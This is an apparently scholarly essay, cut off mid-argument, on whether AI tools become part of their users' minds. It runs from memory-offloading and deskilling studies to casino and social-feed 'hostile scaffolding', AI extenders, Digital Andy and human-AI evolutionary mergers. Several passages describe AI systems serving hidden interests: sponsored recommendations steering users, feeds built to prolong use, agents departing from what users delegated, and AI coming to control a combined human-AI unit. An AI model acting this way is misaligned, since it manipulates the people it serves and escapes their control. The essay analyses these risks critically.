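In *Revisiting the influence of offloading memory on free recall*, Kelly and Risko (2021) studied people's better memory for the beginning and end of a list, which Adams and Aizawa had cited against Otto's notebook. Participants who expected to have an external record, but unexpectedly had to do without it, lost much of the advantage for the beginning but kept the one for the end. Early items usually benefit from deliberate rehearsal, so participants seem to have stopped rehearsing. Having something like a notebook evidently changes the memory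 pattern that Adams and Aizawa cited.

All of this shows reliance on technology. The students could still memorise trivia, since they did so when they thought the computer would erase it.

In the nine experiments of *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil came closer to showing that people incorporate the internet into their minds. Some participants searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others answered without it. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they could explain unrelated matters. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. They also chose images of more active brains when asked which would resemble their own while they were explaining. Adrian Ward found a similar effect in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for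 their own* (2021), which reported eight experiments with 1,917 participants. People who had used Google for a quiz expected to do better on a later quiz without it.

These people treated what they could look up as something they already knew, much as Clark would expect of someone whose mind includes a search engine. But they wrongly predicted how well they would do without it. If Otto claimed he could recite his notebook from memory, he would be wrong under any theory of the mind. The experiments show that people lose track of where their knowledge is kept. This is evidence about how they picture their minds, and only indirect evidence about what their minds contain.

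### Phones and attention

A phone might also affect its owner's thinking when nobody is using it. In *Brain Drain* (2017), Adrian Ward, Kristen Duke and colleagues had about 550 undergraduates silence their phones and leave them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The students then took tests of working memory and reasoning. Those with phones in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. In a second experiment, with about 300 students, the gap was largest among those who said they depended most on their phones, and switching the phone off made no difference.

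Ward's team attributed this to the effort of ignoring the phone. If they are right, the result counts against the idea that a phone is a working part of its owner's mind, because the most dependent owners gained most from its removal. This evidence is not decisive, because the students had no use for a phone in the tests, and people can be distracted by their own memories too.

The effect is in doubt. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda failed to reproduce it in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (2022). A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Tobias Böttger, Michael Poschik and Klaus Zierer, *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (2023), did find a small negative effect overall. At most, these studies show that smartphones distract people, not that people rely on them or lose skills.

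### Skill after automation

Studying the loss of a skill requires people who once had it, such as airline pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, but they had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

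A study of doctors drew much more attention. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń's team compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it.

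This looks like loss of skill, and if so it was fast. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and its other figures suggest that more than the doctors' habits had changed. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the 734 examinations they did with the software. That is below their rate before they had it, although software of this kind has usually raised detection in randomised trials. The centres were also much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one. Tired doctors or healthier patients could account for some of the fall. The study gives a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost, or whether they would regain it after a few weeks without the software.

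Clark predicted in 2003 that brains would come to depend on reliable tools in this way, so he could welcome the result. But a loss of unaided skill is evidence only that the doctor now does better with the software than without it, just as a surgeon does better with a good nurse.

### Writing with a language model

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used electrode caps to record the brain activity of 54 people writing short essays for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Of three groups of 18, one used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions of about 20 minutes. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely coordinated in the unaided writers and least in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay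 they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

The claim that ChatGPT leaves a lasting "cognitive debt" depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. They swapped conditions, so former ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Their brain activity was less coordinated than that of people who had written unaided three times, which is unsurprising because they were doing so for the first time in the experiment. In a comment published in 2025, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the study's small sample, analysis of the electrode data and inconsistent reporting of results.

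The failure to quote is the most striking result. It shows reliance, because people who let a program write their sentences did not take them in. It also counts against incorporation, at least for these essays. Fisher's participants took too much credit for what the internet had supplied, but many of Kosmyna's ChatGPT users hesitated to call the essays fully their own.

Larger and better controlled experiments have since looked at learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17 per cent worse when they took an exam without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, mostly avoided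 the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. The half given an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the rest.

These pupils and developers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one, which may be harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare it with. The teachers' version of the chatbot also shows that the outcome depends on what the designers want the chatbot to do, since both versions were equally available to the pupils but only the teachers' version was set up to make them think.

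### Tools that serve someone else

In most of these studies the tool was meant to help. The Polish software was supposed to find growths and Otto's notebook to get him to the right street, and neither had a competing goal. Aagaard (2020) complained in *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony* that philosophers had come to expect tools in general to be helpful. "4E" covers the theories that thinking is embodied, embedded, enactive or extended, that is, bound up with the body and its surroundings. Aagaard does not dispute that the mind extends, but he objects to a picture of people and technology in which everything cooperates, which he calls the dogma of harmony.

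Timms and Spurrett (2023), in *Hostile Scaffolding*, gave the complaint a formal definition. They use "scaffolding" for any external structure that changes what a task demands of someone's thinking, such as a jacket hung on the bathroom door as a reminder to dress smartly. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines that person's interests and serves somebody else's. To count as hostile, it must also work as it does, or be where it is, partly because of the person who benefits. A bad calendar that wastes its owner's time is therefore not hostile just because a rival happens to profit, but it would be if the rival had recommended it in the hope that it would fail her.

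Scaffolding can also be shallow, like a road sign, which only gives a cue, or deep, like a slide rule, whose moving scales do much of the calculation. Manipulation by cues is well known in biology, and Timms and Spurrett mention fireflies that imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. They were looking for a less familiar case, an external structure that does part of a person's thinking for someone else's benefit, and they found examples in casinos.

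A gambler may have come for fun and may not mind losing some money, so Timms and Spurrett do not assume that she wants to win. They look at a smaller task she faces repeatedly during the evening, deciding whether to keep playing. The casino earns nothing more from her once she stops.

The reels of an old mechanical slot machine gave a player accurate information for this decision. If she watched them long enough, she could form a fair idea of the odds, and if a winning symbol stopped just short of the line, she really had come close. The reels of an electronic machine are no longer a reliable guide, because a random number generator settles the result at once and the machine then arranges the reels to display it. A technique called virtual reel mapping also makes the odds worse than they look.

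Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them the jackpot symbol, but the generator picks from 60 numbers for each reel, only one of which leads to that symbol. The chance of three jackpot symbols is 1 in 60 × 60 × 60, or 1 in 216,000. A player judging by the positions she sees would put it at 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000, which is 27 times too high. The designer can assign the remaining numbers as he likes. If he gives six to the blank just above the jackpot symbol and six to the blank just below, the symbol will stop one place from the line on a fifth of all spins of that reel, compared with a tenth if all 20 positions were equally likely.

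The 1984 patent for the technique openly states that the aim is a machine that players think offers better chances than it does, while staying within the law. Near misses seem to keep people playing, although Timms and Spurrett note that some psychologists dispute this. Manufacturers also worked on how the machines felt to play. Some added a button that let players stop the reels. The button didn't affect the result, but people who used it played for longer.

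Casinos also track individual players. The first system, in 1985, was a punch card with a notch for each jackpot. Modern ones record every bet, how fast a player presses the buttons and when she takes a break. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned to use these records to predict each player's "pain point", the losses at which she was likely to leave. Shortly before she reached it, a "Luck Ambassador" would appear with a voucher for a meal or more play. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos moved to less intrusive methods, such as adding credit directly to the machine.

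In the terms used so far, the tracking system has a goal because it works to keep the woman at the machine and changes its methods when her mood or luck changes. The system pursues this goal only on the casino's behalf, but it influences her decision as she makes it, using information about her habits that she probably doesn't have.

### From the casino to the phone

Sterelny had warned that other people might tamper with Otto's notebook, but he doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common. In 2010 he argued that public resources are hard to turn against anyone in particular. A person who altered the maps in an underground station could not know who would read them or when, and passengers could check them against the maps on the train. Someone who wrote a misleading phrasebook would gain nothing, since he would never meet his victims.

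Timms and Spurrett accept this for maps and phrasebooks but not for casinos or phones. A casino controls the whole room and profits from anyone who walks in. A phone reports where its owner is and what she is doing, and a company can show her something on its screen that nobody else will see, so she has no other copy to check it against. In 2016 Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, called the smartphone a slot machine in the pocket.

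Suppose a woman opens a social media app to see pictures of her sister's baby. The company's software uses a record of what she has lingered on before to estimate how likely she is to watch, reply to or share each post, and it shows the posts with the highest estimates first. It then adds what she does next to the record. For finding the baby pictures, this may be excellent scaffolding, and it is deep, because the software does the sorting she would otherwise have to do.

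She also has to decide when to put the phone down. Unlike a newspaper, the feed has no end to help her stop. If the software has learned that people like her tend to leave after several dull posts, and saves a good one for that moment, it serves the same purpose as the Luck Ambassador. She pays no money, but the company can sell more advertising the longer she stays. The feed can therefore be benign for one of her tasks and hostile for another on the same evening.

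Whether an app is hostile to its user depends on whether she stays longer than is good for her, and the company can reply that she stays because she enjoys it. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested that reply in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Many participants cut their use when they could set limits in advance, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already using their phones only as much as they wanted. The researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use. The other 69 per cent supports the company's reply, and the estimate depends on an economic model of habit, but the experiment does show that time spent on an app is a poor measure of what its users want.

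In *Hostile Scaffolding (MA Dissertation)*, Timms adds Twitter's scoring to the list of deep hostile scaffolds. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen had argued that likes and follower counts tempt people to pursue a simple number instead of what they originally wanted from a conversation. On Timms and Spurrett's definition, this harm is hostile only if someone involved in the scoring benefits from it, and a platform that depends on user activity is an obvious candidate.

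### Whose goals an integrated tool serves

Biology doesn't support the argument, which a defender of harmony might make, that such tools are just badly integrated and would serve our interests if they were really part of us. Timms and Spurrett describe a virus that infects gypsy moth caterpillars. A healthy caterpillar hides in the bark or climbs down to the soil, but an infected one climbs up the tree, dies there and liquefies, which spreads the virus. The virus is thoroughly integrated, since it lives inside the caterpillar's body and works through its muscles, but the climb does the caterpillar no good.

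Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* begins with a human case, the cigarette, which manufacturers refined in ways that made the effects of nicotine more harmful to the smoker. When a smoker buys cigarettes despite resolving not to, the craving may well be his own, but it also benefits the manufacturer that helped produce it.

By 2025 the idea that scaffolding can do harm was familiar enough for Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) to introduce a collection of papers on it, in *Introduction*. They still hold that tools and surroundings make large positive contributions to people's mental lives, but they drop the assumption that the contribution is always positive.

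This creates a difficulty for the argument that AI has no goals apart from ours because it is part of our thinking. Timms and Spurrett take no position on where minds end, so they do not claim that a slot machine is ever part of the gambler's mind. But anyone who accepts the extended mind thesis has to decide whether hostile tools can be parts of a mind. If a tracking system or a feed can be, then part of a person's mind can carry a goal that works against the person, and step 2 of the argument is false. If hostile tools are excluded, step 2 is safe, but we have to know whose interests a tool serves before we can call it part of anyone's mind. A gambler can better judge this by asking who sets the odds and who keeps the money. She cannot judge it by how naturally the machine responds to her, because its makers worked hard to make it respond that way.

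## AI systems as extensions of their users, 2019 to 2026

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) question the usual picture of humans and AI as separate systems whose values and goals somebody has to align. They think this picture suits a self-driving car or a delivery robot, which does its job alone, better than it suits an interactive tool, which only helps a person finish a task. The person's way of doing the task also changes as she gets used to the tool. For example, a clerk who uses a translation program all day produces each sentence together with the program.

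They call an AI system an AI extender if it is coupled so closely with a person's thinking that it works as part of that thinking. By their definition, an extender improves the person's thinking from outside, and the person loses all of the improvement, or more, when it is unavailable. Suppose the clerk translates 10 pages a day unaided and 25 with the program. If she falls back to 10 without it, she has lost exactly what it added. If she manages only 8, her own skill has declined, which is why the definition includes "or more". If she manages 14, she has learned something from the program, and to that extent it has taught her rather than extended her.

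Extenders fall between handing a task over to a program and learning to do it without one. If the clerk gives the program a whole novel and collects the translation later, she has handed the job over, so the program doesn't extend her thinking. Once she has picked up its better turns of phrase, she may no longer need it. When the program works as an extender, she leaves the easy sentences to it, keeps the ones it tends to get wrong and corrects the rest. The result can be better than she or the program would produce alone.

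The definition doesn't prove that the program is part of her mind, because it also covers a reading lamp, which improves her reading only while it is lit. Hernández-Orallo and Vold start by assuming the extended mind thesis and add an account of how AI differs from Otto's notebook. An AI extender does some of the thinking and can learn about its user at the same time. For example, it might detect that a speaker tends to use a certain word just before her best arguments, and then suggest that word to her more often.

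Hernández-Orallo and Vold sort the dangers of extenders into five groups, none of which requires the extender to have a goal of its own. People may lose skills, as the studies of pilots and endoscopists suggest. A company may alter or remove an extender that someone's thinking depends on, or claim to own what that person makes with it. A doctor may get the blame for an extender's mistake, and firms may use people with extenders where the law forbids a machine to act alone. An extender that models its user to raise her score on some measure may end up manipulating her. Schools will have to decide whether to let pupils use their extenders in exams.

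They challenge the usual picture only for AI systems that lack autonomy, because they think an extender must lack it. *Instrumental succession*, a later article, makes the same challenge without this limit. It describes language models as abstractions of human thought and their development as the early stages of a merger between people and machines. But this is mainly a point about where the models came from, which doesn't settle whether their goals can be separate from ours, since the doctors' daughter also got her way of thinking from her parents.

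### Digital Andy

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark again writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) credits him with the term "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning the critical habits people need if the thinking they hand over is to strengthen their own. The need for such habits implies that these tools could harm a person's thinking, even if using them is natural.

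In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether an AI system could have an extended mind itself. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, a separate app converts it into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The app finds the passages whose numbers are most similar and sends them with the question to one of OpenAI's models, which writes the answer.

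The database seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto. One difference is that the model had already learned something about Clark in training. When the researchers disconnected the database and told the model to impersonate Clark, it still gave some reasonable answers, although it failed to connect a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem with his work on prediction. Smart and colleagues don't think this overlap between the model's training and the database matters much. If Inga looked up the museum's address in a notebook even though she could have remembered it, the notebook would guide her just as it guides Otto.

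Smart and his co-authors found another difference more serious. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's model receives passages only when the app supplies them. Every exchange begins and ends with the app, so the model could as easily be considered part of the app's extended system as the app part of the model's. Smart, the lead author, concluded that Digital Andy does not have an extended mind, though his co-authors did not all agree on how much this difference matters.

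Newer models escape the objection, as Smart and colleagues point out, because they can decide when to search the web or use another program. AI agents do this routinely, but then the agent may be the one with the extended mind. Suppose the travel assistant has to find out whether the woman would mind a shared bathroom. It sends her a message, she replies at once, and it acts on her reply without checking it, so she is serving as its notebook. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition allows for this, since they say that people can extend AI systems too. Being an extension of the assistant doesn't show that the woman has no goals apart from the assistant's, so the same inference about the assistant needs a further reason.

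### Helping to form the intention

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that AI can contribute while a person is still working out what she means to say or make, whereas Otto's notebook is useful only once he wants something. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but can't find the word for her complaint about his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she takes it. She already held the opinion, but the colleague helped her form the sentence. Software that knows her work and her way of speaking could soon do the same.

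Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtention" for cases where a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and she keeps some sense of being its author. The name places it between an intention that comes from within and a process that merely extends outside. The person and the system have to work in small steps, as when a program completes a programmer's code as she types. Someone who asks a chatbot for a picture and receives one is instead having a conversation with it, as she might with a designer. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare midtention to pottery with clay that anticipates the potter's hands and starts to shape itself.

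People's sense of authorship is weak evidence of who contributed what, since people who have just searched the internet overrate what they know without it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate the danger with a diner in AI glasses who hesitates over a wine list. A voice in her ear recommends a white wine that suits the fish, the hot day and her tastes. Two other wines would have suited her equally well, but the maker of this one paid for the recommendation. She may well feel that she wanted this wine all along.

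They deny that the software has purposes in the full sense. They call its output "purpose-structured", because the software learned from things that people made for a purpose and further training keeps it within what people want. A stop sign likewise has a purpose without knowing anything about cars. If an AI system used traffic data to arrange new signs for a whole city, their purposes would still come from people. But a system that kept rearranging the signs until accidents fell would have a goal in the minimal sense that a thermostat has one. The comparison supports the claim that the goal belongs to the city, but it doesn't show that there is no goal.

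In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what makes an AI system's outputs mean anything. Most of the book adapts theories of human language to machines, but near the end they suggest another strategy, "incorporate!", which treats AI systems as parts of our extended minds. On this view, what the systems do is what we do, and interpreting them is a way of examining ourselves.

Treating an AI system as part of its user's mind would reveal little about goals, as an earlier example in Cappelen and Dever's book shows. A programmer trains a system to assess loan applications, first by telling it which past borrowers defaulted, then what each mistake cost. Finally he shows it only how the bank's finances are doing. Profits rise, but he no longer knows what the system looks for in an application. Saying that it looks for loans that improve the bank's finances doesn't answer the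 question. A human adviser who said this about his own method would be explaining why he looks for certain features without saying which ones. If the system were part of the programmer's mind, he would be looking for something he couldn't name. Cappelen and Dever accept that much the same problems of interpretation would remain.

Some researchers think AI's influence begins before a person has an intention for it to help complete. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking, or System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), who argue in the position paper *AI as Part of Self* that alignment researchers should study a person and an AI as one system, adopt a proposal for a "System 0" that comes before both. In System 0, AI filters and arranges information before a person consciously considers it. Their example is recommendation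 software, which infers what people like and selects what they see. If the travel assistant shows the woman three hotels in Lisbon, she can compare them carefully and never think about the hundreds it left out.

They admit that nobody has directly tested System 0, and that claims developed mainly for chat models may not hold for agents. They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is the amount by which knowing one party's choices reduces uncertainty about the other's. For a person's choices X and a system's choices Y, it is the same in both directions: I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). It would be high if the travel assistant had learned the woman's tastes perfectly, and equally high if she had come to accept whatever it offered. The measure could therefore show that they were coupled, but not whose preferences were shaping the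 choices.

### A notebook, a chat model and an agent

Clark and Chalmers's trust-and-glue conditions are a more definite test of whether a tool is part of someone's mind. The table applies them to Otto's notebook, a chat model used daily, and a long-running agent such as the travel assistant.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Chat model | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes; he carries it everywhere | Usually, but the provider can change or withdraw it | Works even while the user sleeps, but the provider can change or withdraw it |
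| Easy to use | Yes; he turns to the page | Yes, though a different wording may bring a different answer | Easy to instruct, but its many steps are hard to follow |
| Automatically believed | Yes | By some users; careful ones check | Often acts before the user has anything to believe or doubt |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes; he wrote the entries himself | Only what the user told it earlier; most answers are new to her | The user approved the task, but seldom each choice |

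A provider controls whether its AI system stays available, whereas the stationer had no such control over Otto's notebook. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when a system has become part of the environment in which someone thinks, she experiences limits on the system as limits on her own thinking. It holds that a provider needs a good justification for disrupting this relationship, whether or not the system is strictly part of her mind. That seems right, so a user's complaint about losing a familiar model doesn't establish that her mind extended into it.

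The provider's power to change the model also means that a system might pass the test now and fail it later. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, points out that Clark and Chalmers never say who should check that a tool still meets the conditions. He thinks they tacitly leave this to the person, who may no longer be able to do it once an AI system has begun to influence her judgement. He therefore proposes "maintainability" as a further condition, so that humans still decide whether to keep using the tool. This is compatible with automatic belief, because a person can review a tool from time to time and trust it automatically in between, as drivers do with brakes that are inspected every year.

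Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that people shouldn't automatically believe a language model. A sensible person checks its answers, because it may express as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one. They cite research from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, regardless of accuracy. They also regard people's failure to check as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended," because its user doesn't believe it automatically, as the test for an extended mind requires.

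The objection succeeds for careful users, but the condition concerns what people actually do, and many people don't check a model's output. Clark told Sterelny that a notebook is part of Otto's mind as long as Otto reads it without suspicion. The same answer would apply to a chat model, with the awkward result that the model would be part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's.

A defender could avoid this by requiring less than complete trust. People sometimes doubt their own memories, such as when they go back to check whether they locked the door, but those memories are still part of their minds. The clerk who knows which sentences the program gets wrong can check those and automatically accept the others. This is the most plausible way for a chat model to pass, and more reliable models would make it easier. Margondai and colleagues prefer to speak of AI extenders because that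 idea does not require automatic belief.

A long-running agent is harder to count as an extension of its user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines cases in which agents depart from what users expected when they delegated a task, and looks for ways to oversee agents without constant supervision. A user who watches every step isn't trusting the agent automatically, while one who looks away can't have endorsed most of its choices, because she never sees them.

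### The husband at the reunion

Even if an AI system meets all four conditions, the argument about minds still requires a step from "part of my mind" to "no goals of its own". Couples are a good test of this step because Hernández-Orallo and Vold agree with Clark and Chalmers that one partner can extend the other's mind.

A retired headmistress who can no longer remember names might take her husband to every school reunion. As each former pupil approaches, he murmurs a name, and she uses it without hesitation. She taught these people and told him about them at the time, so he meets even the fourth condition. If anything outside her head stores her beliefs, he does. But he wants to be home by ten, and she would happily stay until midnight. So a part of her mind can have a goal she doesn't share.

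A defender can give the answer that worked for the waiter, that only the husband's memory for names is part of her mind and his wish to go home is not. But at half past nine he sees a talkative man coming and pretends not to know him. She can't greet the man by name, the conversation is short, and they catch the early train. The husband has pursued his own goal through the memory she relies on. A defender could say that he stopped being part of her mind when he held back the name. But then, as with hostile tools, she would have to know whose interests he was serving before she could call him part of it.

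Proponents have a better reply. The husband is a person who had wishes before he met her and who gets tired at parties, whereas a program that completes sentences has no life outside its work and shows no sign of wanting to be elsewhere. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that a tool's lack of autonomy is crucial to counting it as an extension rather than a collaborator. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also deny that today's generative systems are autonomous agents. On this view, an AI extender by definition has no goals of its own.

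This reply is hard to reconcile with Hernández-Orallo and Vold's remark about couples, since husbands and wives are autonomous. It is still a good reason not to treat every AI tool like the husband, but it makes the extended mind thesis unnecessary to the argument. If a system has no goals of its own because it lacks autonomy, it would still have none if it were not part of anyone's mind.

The extended-mind argument covers less as developers give agents more freedom to choose intermediate goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies agents by whose goals they pursue. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from people. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer has delegated agency, because it acts on her behalf within limits she has set. An always-present personal assistant is "symbiotic" because it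 also acts for someone else but stays continuously coupled to that person. On this classification, the assistant is supposed to pursue its user's goals because she has authorised it to act for her, and the close coupling alone would not make its goals hers.

The travel assistant that booked the room in Lisbon acted on its own initiative. If an extender must lack autonomy, the assistant was not extending the woman's mind when it made the booking, and proponents cannot use the extended mind to show that the goal was hers. If it was still part of her mind, it may have used what it remembered about her for a purpose she didn't share, as the husband did. Deciding whether that purpose belonged to the developer or the assistant would require a separate test of goal ownership.

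Suppose the developer now removes the assistant's power to book, so that it only suggests hotels while she plans. Many travellers might welcome this. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people strongly preferred AI that assists them to AI with full control. The case for treating the new version as part of her thinking is stronger, and there is less reason to suspect that it has a goal of its own. But if it suggests the more expensive hotel just as she hesitates, she may book the room herself and feel that it was her own idea. The developer will still earn its extra commission.

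## Humans and AI as a single evolving unit, 2023 to 2026

The extended mind thesis describes one person joined to one tool, but whole lineages can also join over many generations. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living in close association with an archaeon, another single-celled organism, and ended up inside it. The bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. They have lost most of their genes and cannot multiply outside the cell.

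Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition, because organisms that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The same thing happened when single cells formed bodies. The larger thing is an evolutionary individual if natural selection can act on it as a whole, which requires that such things vary, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. A horse meets these conditions, but a horse and its rider do not, however well they work together, because the pair does not produce new pairs that resemble it.

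The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks that a person and an AI device could quite soon meet the conditions for evolving as a single unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he points out that children already resemble their parents, so only inheritance between the AI devices is missing. Copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to the child's device would provide it.

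In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing interdependence could produce such an individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI systems influence people's choice of partner and their access to jobs and education, people and AI shape each other, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide. These signs show dependence, which also exists between riders and horses, but they do not show reproduction.

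Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Humans would then supply energy much as mitochondria do in cells, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes them as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier evolutionary transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. That history is a good reason to expect the combined entity to last, but it gives humans little reassurance about becoming parts of it.

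### Three routes to a new individual

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) examines more strictly what a merger would require. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people, and not from outside it, as the bacterium did. He describes three routes to such a merger.

On the first, AI systems persist and improve but have no offspring. A developer retrains a model, keeps what works and replaces the old version. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. They could still affect human evolution, for instance if people who used them well had more children than people who didn't. In his extreme case, institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the humans would reproduce. The AI would be part of the environment in which selection acts on them,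 as climate is, and the humans and AI would not form a new individual.

The second route requires AI systems that reproduce and pass variations on to their copies. They could then form partnerships with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. Each side would start with its own reproductive interests, so Rainey expects conflict, and he thinks the partners would need ways to police each other, punish cheating or choose whom to work with.

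On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. Suppose the woman who went to Lisbon leaves her daughter her travel assistant, with its record of quiet rooms and expensive hotels, and a law gives every child an assistant derived from those of its parents. If families with certain kinds of assistant then had more children, selection would act on family and assistant together. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual, and notes that parents already pass on devices, subscriptions and settings. But the rule would have to hold for many generations, and few software products last even one generation. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper does not predict that such a transition will happen.

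### The dog that became a disease

Dogs can catch a cancer from one another. Its cells descend from the tumour of a dog that died thousands of years ago, not from the sick dog's own body, and they have kept evolving as they spread. Rainey calls this a transmissible cancer. Tasmanian devils and some shellfish get such cancers too.

Where something came from does not determine whose interests it serves. The mitochondrion began as an outsider and became indispensable, whereas the tumour began as part of a dog and now lives at the expense of dogs. Berggruen infers sameness from shared origin, but that reasoning would apply just as well to the tumour. Rainey himself concludes that AI's human origin "would confer no protection". If selection came to act on people and AI together, it would favour whichever part was better at controlling the whole, and people could end up as the controlled part,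 like the mitochondrion.

Such cancers are rare, and most of what a lineage produces never becomes independent. Duplicated genes, for example, stay in the genome, and tools and languages still depend on the people who use them. The cancers prove that a lineage can produce something that turns against it, but they don't show how likely AI is to do so.

A completed merger would not necessarily create a single mind either. An oak, for example, is an evolutionary individual but doesn't think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human-AI combination would need to count as one thinker as well as one evolutionary individual.

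### AI as the next symbiosis

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas believes that a major transition is already under way, and he is much more optimistic about it. He makes the case in chapter 10 of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which appears online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*. In his history, farming, cities, steam engines and electricity each bound people more closely to one another and to their technology. Unlike New Yorkers, the Pirahã of the Amazon can walk into the jungle with nothing and return three days later with baskets of food. He thinks a nuclear explosion in space that wrecked every electronic device in the United States would cause mass death today, whereas in 1924 most people would have carried on.

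Agüera y Arcas takes his definition from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who set out the theory of major transitions. In such a transition, formerly independent things come to replicate only as a whole, they divide the labour, and new ways of storing and transmitting information arise. AI fits the second and third features well, but not the first, because people can still have children without it. Agüera y Arcas could reply that billions of people could not feed their children without machines. That is true, but so far they depend more on tractors and power stations than on language models for their food.

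His other argument for continuity is that human knowledge is collective. Individuals know surprisingly little, he says, citing a study in which most people could not correctly draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle. He describes humanity's achievements as collective and language models as "compressed distillations" of that collective intelligence. He infers that "they are human intelligence," whether or not they resemble individual people.

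This is a fair description of what the models learned from, but we can infer less from it about what they will do with that material. A burglar who has read a family's diaries knows what the family knows but still wants to steal their silver. Agüera y Arcas himself observes that models can imitate jealous and possessive people because they have to understand such people to deal with them, and that we would rather the models didn't behave that way.

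His account of dominance gives a better reason for optimism. Apes of the same species compete for food, mates and rank, and he thinks people project this rivalry onto AI, which has no use for our food or our partners. Asking whether AI will be our boss may be like asking whether farmers domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated farmers. The absence of this rivalry removes one motive for conflict, but AI systems do need electricity and computer chips, and two parties can compete for those without caring about rank.

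### Ants, tents and paperclips

Agüera y Arcas also attacks an assumption behind many fears about AI, that an intelligent system is one that maximises a single quantity. His argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who always moves to the option with the higher value, on one fixed scale, can never go round in a circle.
2. People do go round in circles.
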